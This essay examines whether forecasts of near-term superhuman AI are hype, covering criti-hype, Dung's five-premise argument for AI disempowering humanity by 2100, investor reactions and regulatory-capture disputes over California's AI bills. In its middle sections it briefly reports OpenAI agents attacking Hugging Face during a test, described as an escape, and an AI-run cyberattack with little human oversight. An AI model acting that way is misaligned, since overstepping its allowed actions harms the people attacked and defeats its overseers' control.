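# Near-term AI timelines as industry hype and ideology: the critique and what it shows

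## The claim that superhuman AI is near, and the critique of its sources

Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build systems that do nearly all mental work better than people do. Many of their employees expect to succeed within a few years, and some warn that such systems could end humanity. Critics, including journalists, social scientists and computer scientists, reply that these forecasts are hype, meaning exaggerated claims that attract money, attention or authority. They often ask who employs the forecasters, what the forecasters stand to gain and which ideas influenced them. It is an open question whether any of this counts against the claim that superhuman AI is near, or only against some of the people who make it.

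On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers want), backed him up. CBS News quoted his post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

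Critics responded within days. Thomas Dekeyser, who teaches at the University of Southampton and has written a history of people refusing machines, was interviewed for NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He said the story of existential risk makes AI look ultrapowerful, which suits companies seeking immense investment. The interviewer had already told listeners that Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that presenting AI as a technology that could destroy everyone also presents it as one that deserves a huge share of society's resources, but he said he did not doubt the two researchers' good faith.

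Coxon had expected the charge and had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is marketing. It rejected both.

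### Timelines and the timing premise

Hubinger's figure implies a forecast about technology. He gave the figure as his personal view, not Anthropic's, and added that the risk from today's models remains low, as Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. So the danger he has in mind comes almost entirely from systems that nobody has built yet. Anyone who puts that danger above 10% within a decade must also put the chance that someone builds such a system in that time at about 10% or higher.

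A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is a *timeline*. The two levels that come up most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is vastly better than humans in nearly all of them. Neither term has a settled meaning, which is part of the dispute, and two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different things. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* compared the usual definition of AGI, performance at least as good as the average person's on any cognitive task, with that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose test is whether a machine can replace a "median" human. Both definitions leave out empathy and much else that people count as intelligence, so Prospect called the concept arbitrary and scientifically meaningless.

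An argument for AI risk does not have to refer to AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it does not surpass all of them. But every such argument needs a *timing premise*, the claim that dangerous AI can or will exist by some stated date.

It is easiest to see in an argument that somebody has laid out in full. Most warnings about AI come without one, a gap that the philosopher Leonard Dung set out to fill. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, where "disempower" means that humans can no longer determine their own future. Extinction is one way for that to happen, and the one he thinks most likely. He has five premises, and in his wording the first is:

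1. "By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity."

The other four, in brief:

2. If humanity can build such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, at least some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it will not try to do what its designers want.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

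The fifth is close to a tautology because Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense. He says the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him, since Carlsen would win if he tried. Similarly, humanity is capable of building a system if it would be built given enough effort from states and companies to build it and little enough effort to stop them.

The argument is logically valid, so its conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true together. Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. Suppose a reader assigns 80% to the first premise, assigns 80% to each of the next three if the earlier ones hold, and treats the fifth as certain. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Lowering only the first premise to 10% reduces that minimum to about 5%. The first is Dung's timing premise because it is the only one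 that places the technology within reach by the date, while the other four concern what follows if it is.

### How Dung supports the premise

Dung does not think superintelligence is necessary. He expects that many AI systems would be enough if they beat humans just in fields that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. He reasons that humans came to dominate other mammals through superior cognition, and that AI would have the further advantages of speed, stamina and number. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one, so whoever can train a dangerous system can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

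The rest concerns whether anyone could build such a thing by 2100, and here Dung relies most on scaling. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their predictions improve smoothly as developers increase model size, training data or computing power, provided that the other two do not run short. The relationship is a power law, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in one factor cuts the prediction error by the same proportion. Dung concedes that the law covers only prediction, and that nobody can tell from it which other abilities will appear. But other abilities did appear, and he knew of no important ability that scale had failed to improve. The distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4, the OpenAI model available when he wrote, seemed to him a good deal larger than the distance from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning.

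Dung also relies on a 2020 projection of computing power by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that computing gets cheaper and that a growing economy can spend more on training AI. Cotra estimates that the computation available for training a leading model will rise by about ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, between 2025 and 2100. If scaling is enough for AGI, an increase of that size should be more than sufficient.

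In case that is not enough, Dung adds that some other breakthrough could come before 2100. Historians usually date the field of AI from 1956, so it was 67 years old when he was writing, and more years than that remained until 2100. He calls the whole case tentative and says the difficulty of prediction should discourage confidence in either direction.

Dung answers two objections to the premise. The first is that a catastrophe such as an all-out nuclear war could wreck the world economy and stop technological progress. He accepts this and tells readers to lower their confidence according to how likely they think such a catastrophe is. The second is that deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks used in current systems, lacks some ingredient of intelligence. Researchers have suggested that it lacks causal models of the world, a body, or the ability to learn from little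 data, among other things. Dung replies that existing language models already have versions of most of these, and that the sceptics need to explain exactly what is missing and why more scale will not supply it.

Neither objection concerns the motives of the people who forecast AGI. Dung does cite commercial interest, but to support the second premise. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have invested enormous sums in AI and expect to profit from it, so he infers that someone will build whatever can be built. Critics of the industry infer from the same investment that the industry's forecasts deserve less trust.

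### "By 2100" and "by the end of the decade"

The year 2100 is a compromise. Dung says a later date would make the argument more plausible, while an earlier one would make the conclusion more radical and more important in practice. Public warnings usually give a much earlier date. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By November 2026 he was speaking of highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

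A forecast for 2030 needs stronger assumptions than one for 2100. It cannot rely on seventy more years of cheaper computing, and it leaves little time for a new breakthrough. It depends on present methods being nearly sufficient, or on something greatly speeding up research. Coxon expects the speed-up. He fears that AI systems will start building their own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, and so compress decades of research into months. Dung says explicitly that his first premise does not depend on any such acceleration. A reader can therefore accept "by 2100" and reject "by 2030" without contradiction, and an objection that refutes the early date may not refute the late one. Most of the forecasts that critics call hype give early dates.

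### Two ways of objecting

An estate agent tells a couple that prices on a street will rise by a fifth within two years. Their surveyor disagrees because the council has just approved four hundred new flats nearby and the largest local employer is about to close. The wife's brother also disagrees, but says only that the agent earns a commission if they buy.

The surveyor has made a *direct objection*, an argument against a claim based on evidence about its subject matter, whoever makes the claim. The brother has offered a *genealogical critique*, an argument against a belief based on its causes, its holders' motives or the interests it serves. If an economist with nothing to sell had made the same forecast, the surveyor's objection would still apply but the brother's would not. Some philosophers would add that the brother risks committing the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a claim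 is false merely from its origin.

What causes a forecast, what motivates it and whose interests it serves can be different things. The agent may want the commission, or she may sincerely believe her optimistic forecast after twenty years among colleagues who always talk prices up. Or the forecast may benefit the agency, whatever she thinks or wants. Dekeyser's remark on the radio was about interests, since he spoke of whom the story benefits and made no claim about what researchers think or want.

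Coxon met both kinds of objection. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, made a direct one in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejected the idea of human extinction by 2030 but defended Coxon against attacks on his character. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared that position with the reflexive response of many left-leaning critics, that the companies are "just trying to scare us". Seymour made both kinds of objection in one article. He called the warnings a sales pitch, and he also argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. This second objection is direct, but it targets Dung's fourth premise, that AI would *try* to harm anyone, and has little bearing on dates.

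The genealogical critique takes several forms. One holds that warnings of enormous danger serve as advertising, because they imply that the product is enormously powerful. The tactic would look strange in another industry, as Newport shows in *Dear AI Companies* by imagining Ford publishing a slick paper to announce that its own pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. A second, political form holds that talk of a future catastrophe helps companies shape the rules meant to bind them (regulatory capture) and distracts the public from harms that data centres and chatbots are already causing.

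Other critics treat the expectation of superhuman AI as the ideology of a particular movement. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, for example, sees it as a techno-utopian dream that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil described well before the current boom. The last form of the critique treats the forecast as a self-fulfilling promise, which attracts the money that is then spent trying to make it true. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), says that investors are giving AI companies hundreds of billions of dollars on the promise of AIs that can do your job. An estate agent's forecast of rising prices can work the same way, because buyers who believe it bid against one another and push prices up.

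## Warnings of danger as advertising

Before the chatbot boom, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that his own colleagues' warnings about technology served to advertise it. In his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he wrote that sellers of self-driving cars, blockchains and artificial intelligence kept promising enormous changes to society, and that many critics repeated these promises as warnings without asking whether they were true. He called this *criti-hype*, or "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin).

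Two of Vinsel's examples concern social media. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google and Facebook gather enough data about people to predict and steer their behavior. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) makes a similar case, partly through acted scenes in which one actor plays the algorithms that keep a teenage boy on his phone. Vinsel objected that Zuboff and the film-makers credit the companies with the same power that the companies claim when they sell advertising space. He thought there was only weak evidence that targeted advertisements control people to that extent, and critics who accept the claim without checking it help the companies sell advertising.

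Vinsel also suggested why academics do this. Since the 1990s, public and private funders have paid scholars to study the ethics of one "emerging" technology after another, and a scholar who concludes that the latest one will change very little weakens the case for her own grant. So he was also making a genealogical critique, in his case of the critics. He continued to criticize them in a 2024 essay. *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of that essay from NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, describes him chiding progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology in public and then choose to study a much-hyped invention that hardly anyone uses yet.

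### From the critics to the companies

Other writers soon applied the term "criti-hype" to the people selling the technology. Cory Doctorow took it up in 2021. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with Doctorow's later complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". The presenter of *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, admits in the introduction that Vice's technology reporters are often fond of criti-hype, then adds that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

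Vinsel accuses outside critics of believing a salesman. An executive who warns about his own product has not been fooled by one, so the accusation against him must instead be that his warning works as sales talk, whether he means it to or not. Both accusations assume that the claims are inflated, since that is part of what "criti-hype" means. Anyone who applies the word to a warning about superintelligence therefore needs separate reasons to think that the technology cannot do what the warning says.

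Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote the best-known book-length version of the critique, *The AI Con* (2025). Its sixth chapter is about *boosters*, who promise abundance from AI, and *doomers*, who warn of catastrophe. Bender and Hanna argue that the two groups, which journalists tend to present as opponents, both expect an all-powerful AI, treat its arrival as inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will be good or bad for us. A debate on those terms leaves out anyone who doubts that such an AI is coming. Bender made the same complaint about the coverage of Coxon's resignation, lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, broadcasters believed both boosters and doomers too readily and put everyone else in the "sceptics box".

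The complaint about coverage is fair. A viewer who hears one booster and one doomer hears them agree on the main factual question, and may take it as settled. But the premise they share may still be true. "Inevitable" is also a poor description of what some doomers believe, since people do not usually campaign against things they think nobody can prevent. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sells no AI, want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, protesters stood outside its headquarters demanding a ban on models that can build their own successors, as The Standard reported.

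Critics could point to a specific motive after Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Days later the company published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were issuing similar warnings while raising historic sums. After Coxon resigned in September, the technology critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, described tales of rogue agents and collapsing civilisation as a way to win press coverage and impress potential investors.

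Seymour applied Vinsel's word to the researchers' warnings and then extended it further. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises two of his cases. The first is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Seymour says that OpenAI had given the agents tools and loosened their safety restrictions, so they did what OpenAI had set them up to do, and the story of an escape merely made them look powerful. He objects to how people described the attack, which certainly happened. Hugging Face disclosed it first, on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

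Seymour's second case is OpenAI's announcement that thousands of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. He objects that OpenAI had built on results by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that the work had not been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still counted the problem as unsolved. Those are good reasons to be cautious about the proof. But the announcement is ordinary hype rather than "criti-hype", because a company announcing a proof is not criticising anything.

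Gary Marcus took Coxon's warning more seriously, though he thought its dates were too early. In the passage Talking Points Memo reproduced, he called Coxon's account disconcerting and plausible as a first-hand view of how two leading companies think.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the advertising argument has three steps:

1. If AI could kill everyone, it must be extremely powerful.
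2. If it is extremely powerful, it must be extremely valuable.
3. People who believe that it is extremely valuable will invest in the companies that make it, buy their products or go to work for them.

So a warning of extinction brings a company money, customers and staff. ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) says roughly that if Anthropic's latest creation is powerful enough to destroy the internet, maybe its creators deserve a trillion dollars from people who hope to own a piece of that power. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely "handle some work emails".

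The first step, from danger to power, holds only when the harm comes from what the product does well. In Newport's comparison, Ford's trucks are dangerous because Ford built them badly, and nobody would infer from the fires that they have excellent engines. Warnings of extinction meet the condition, because a system that could defeat all of humanity would have to be very capable. But they are mostly warnings about future systems, as Hubinger's was. Serazio's joke depends on crediting an existing chatbot with the power of a machine that does not exist. A customer who wants help with email this week has no reason to accept that, but an investor has more reason, since a share is a claim on the company's future earnings.

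The second step has a gap. Power is worth money only to somebody who controls it, and in the scenario that Coxon and Hubinger fear, the company has lost control. Its shares are worthless, and its shareholders are dead along with everyone else. An investor would find the warning attractive only if they believed in the power and thought the company would probably keep control of it.

An investor can believe a warning of extinction and still ignore it when deciding what to buy. If he accepts Hubinger's lower bound, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and expects huge profits in the other 90% of cases, the danger reduces his expected profit by a tenth. It may reduce the price he is willing to pay by even less, because in the bad case he dies whether or not he bought the shares, and his money would have been no use to him anywhere else. Investors' indifference to talk of extinction therefore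 doesn't show that they think it false.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. Researchers normally published such models, but OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It said it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, presents this as an early example of using fear to sell. According to the column, OpenAI eventually distributed the software, and the only result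 was that people became more curious about what it was building.

The case fits the first step well. The danger came from GPT-2's skill at writing plausible text, which outsiders could partly judge from the samples and the small version. The warning also won OpenAI far more attention than a technical paper on language modelling usually gets.

It is harder to show that the warnings attracted investment. In July 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, Microsoft announced that it would invest a billion dollars in the company. That timing fits the critics' account. But OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March to raise large sums, and Microsoft was gaining a big customer for its cloud computing business. Microsoft might well have invested the same amount if OpenAI had published the whole model in February without comment.

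OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look overdone in hindsight, though better models did bring automated spam within a few years. OpenAI was worried about what people would do with a text generator that already existed, and its warning contained no forecast of AGI. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws in software, to a few vetted companies. The column presents this as the same tactic, but that decision also concerned the use of an existing model and included no forecast of AGI.

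### What investors made of the warnings

Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) appeared two days after Coxon resigned. Its reporter asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. He said "No", and that whether a company will end civilisation does not usually come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were looking at revenue, given how fast the companies had grown. He added that the kind of public attention Anthropic was getting is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company presents itself to investors before selling shares.

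Axios also described how danger could lead to profit without the second step. If AI is a serious threat, governments and companies will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves, so it goes from an optional purchase to a "must buy". This makes sense for cyberattacks, since a bank that fears AI-equipped hackers may well pay for an AI that finds the holes in its software first. It makes much less sense for extinction, because there is no obvious product a bank could buy for protection.

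Other investors saw risks in the warnings. Paul Kedrosky told Axios that opinion was "all over the map" and that some expected the talk of doom to backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure like that of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. OpenAI announced that it would not list its shares in 2026 because of possible safety problems, according to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026), while Anthropic argued that a listing would make it more transparent and therefore safer.

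These comments come from a handful of people during one excited week. They are decent evidence that the warnings did not frighten investors away, but weaker evidence that the warnings attracted anyone. If Sarma is right that investors do not think about extinction at all, a warning of extinction does not advertise anything to them.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because a company writes its prospectus for people who may buy its shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already asked how the lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* relays Reuters' count that about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body covered risks and 48 covered the business, whereas SpaceX, which owns the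 AI developer xAI, gave risks about 38 of its 277 pages. These page counts show little, because companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose the risks to their business, and full disclosure helps protect them from later lawsuits.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read the public version of the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction sells shares, it passed up its best opportunity to use it. A critic could answer that the public warnings had already served as advertising, and that lawyers edit a prospectus to guard against lawsuits. Still, in the same document Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than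 industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

Anthropic's shares went on sale on 18 November and raised $81 billion, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Reports of its value at the end of the first day's trading conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion, and the AFP report in The Standard gives $1.3 trillion. We can't tell from either figure how much the warnings contributed to the valuation. According to thezvi, Anthropic had taken in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the quarter before, and investors could pay a high price for that growth without considering the warnings.

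Recruitment is the part of the third step with the clearest history. Seymour recalls that fear of dangerous AI was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a competitor to Google's DeepMind, and that Elon Musk, an early funder, kept warning of extinction. Anthropic's seven founders later left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. But these people came because they believed in the danger and wanted to do something about it. They did not need to infer that AI would be valuable, so the advertising argument does not describe them well. The same belief can also lead staff to leave a company, as Coxon did.

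### The cursed microwave

Few companies advertise that their product may kill the customer. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family, so that they can never work again, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would see the man out and call the FBI. The percentages match real estimates. Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Smith adds that people with less to sell say similar things. In a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third gave a probability of 10% or more to extinction or something comparable.

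The critics can answer that the warnings are meant for investors and the advertisements for consumers. Serazio, who has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He mentions spots that urge viewers to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. ScheerPost accepts that talk of danger may make people hate the industry. But this answer gives up the part of the third step that says the warnings bring in customers. The argument then depends on the warnings attracting investors, and there is little evidence for that.

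If warnings of danger are advertising, it is unclear why a company would use them when it could tell investors directly that its technology is powerful, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. The Straits Times column offers an answer from psychology, where studies since the 1940s have found that speakers who admit weaknesses in their case can be more persuasive, especially with educated or sceptical listeners. In the best known of these studies, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would last a long time. Only one of the talks included opposing arguments. It was more persuasive to the men who had disagreed at the outset and to the better educated, and less persuasive to the rest. Investors who have learned to ignore boasts may likewise believe a company that admits its technology is dangerous.

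The speaker in Hovland's experiment conceded a few points and still won the argument, but an AI company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four concedes far more, and this has made it enemies. Donald Trump called such fears "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia called them a "distraction". Huang's dismissal is hard for the critics to explain, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large AI developer and would gain as much as anyone if warnings of extinction drew money into AI.

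Serazio says the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", so his argument does not depend on Amodei's motives. That makes the charge a claim about effects. Supporting it would require evidence that the warnings brought in money that would not have come otherwise, and nobody quoted by Axios offered any.

### Does the pitch depend on AGI being near?

Most of the advertising value of danger warnings does not depend on short AI timelines. Customers care about what a product does now. The argument that they "must buy" AI because it is dangerous requires only AI that is good at hacking, which already exists. GPT-2 attracted attention in 2019 because it wrote fluent paragraphs. Warnings about jobs advertise AI more directly than warnings about extinction. When Amodei says that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, employers can infer that they might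 save on wages.

Timing matters more to investors. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a trillion dollars of profit that arrives in three years is worth about $750 billion today, while the same profit in thirty years is worth about $57 billion. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion in hand, so it cannot wait decades for the revenue. He describes its core business plan as getting AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in persuading investors that very capable systems are close. Timing also affects recruitment, since a researcher who thinks the danger is fifty years away has little reason to change jobs this year.

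A company can attract investors and customers without warning that its systems will kill everybody. It could tell investors that AGI is three years away and will be wonderful, or frighten people into buying with warnings about jobs and cyberattacks. The Straits Times column observed in spring 2026 that the industry's leaders had done roughly that, and that they now talked less about existential risk. Five months later, Coxon and Hubinger revived the warning of existential risk and gave a date.

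## Regulatory capture and distraction from present harms

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety rules. Executives seldom ask for their own products to be licensed. Investors and rival developers suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that its competitors could not afford to follow. Campaigners against the harms of existing AI suspected it of wanting rules for future systems that would not affect its current business.

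Both suspicions amount to a charge of *regulatory capture*. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define this as policy that goes against the public interest because companies influenced the people who made it. The definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good law and bad laws that companies did not influence.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

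The classic account is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that established firms often welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new firms out. This works when obeying a rule costs every firm about the same. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits and safety staff. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it. The large company might gladly pay if the rule removed enough competitors. Critics who apply this argument to AI say that fear of a catastrophe persuades legislators to pass a rule they would otherwise find excessive.

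Yann LeCun has made this charge for years. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it, so rules that hold developers responsible for later misuse are hardest on companies that publish. In a 2023 post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He repeated the accusation in 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to shut out open models.

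David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

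Amodei replied to Baker on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. Sacks then wrote that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers went ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

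But an AI company costs much more to start than a restaurant, and the comparison leaves out this existing barrier. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the theory of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A company that can pay for the computing can also pay for an audit. The charge is more plausible for start-ups that build products on free models, because they would lose those models if a rule discouraged Meta or others from publishing them.

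Those who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture made by companies and investors, citing statements by LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a quarrel between theories of danger, in which Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that it will spread faster than anyone can contain it. Each man's theory suits his business. Huang, for example, sells chips to anyone who trains a model.

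### Rules that leave present business alone

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google dismissed her, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Meredith Whittaker makes a similar complaint. She is president of the messaging app Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In June 2026 Daily Sabah quoted her as saying that "the real danger is not in the future" but already here, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and the concentration of power.

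*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. The company's profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control, and if it does not, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. The company loses no money in the near term either way, and its safety research makes it look responsible in the meantime. By contrast, a rule against biased hiring software or low pay for the workers who label training data would cost it money this year.

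This reasoning applies to talk and research about extinction, but not to every policy meant to prevent it. Having to get a licence before training its next model would cost a company money at once, and a pause in training would cost far more. So whether the warnings are convenient depends on which rules the companies ask for. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders noted that companies were asking for different rules in different places: Altman and Zuckerberg were promoting rules that would be expensive for start-ups to follow, while large American companies lobbied the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its strictest requirements.

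Sacks's theory and Whittaker's predict different lobbying. If Sacks is right, the companies that warn of catastrophe should support costly rules that also bind their smaller rivals. If Whittaker is right, they should support weak rules or rules about distant dangers, and resist anything that affects what they do now.

### What the companies supported and opposed

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first big test. It would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop, to prevent disasters such as an attack with biological weapons. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, though the company might have been expected to welcome it. OpenAI argued that only a federal framework would preserve America's lead, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will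 slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Trade associations wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's costs to California's economy were real while the harms it addressed were "theoretical", and quoted a study saying that large language models pose no existential threat (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024). So the industry's lobbyists used the sceptics' arguments to resist regulation while some of its executives warned of extinction.

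After helping to shape amendments to the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The amended bill no longer created a state body to oversee AI models (Fortune, 2024). A company that wanted a regulator to keep out its rivals would have tried to save that body. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

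A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, before it became law. Amodei told KQED that the tests in the earlier bill might have quickly become outdated, and that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported this exemption and had proposed an early version of it.

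The costs of SB 53 therefore fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, and they are small. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported penalties of up to $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, but the enacted law caps them at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold, and about 0.014% for Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $7 billion a year by that October.

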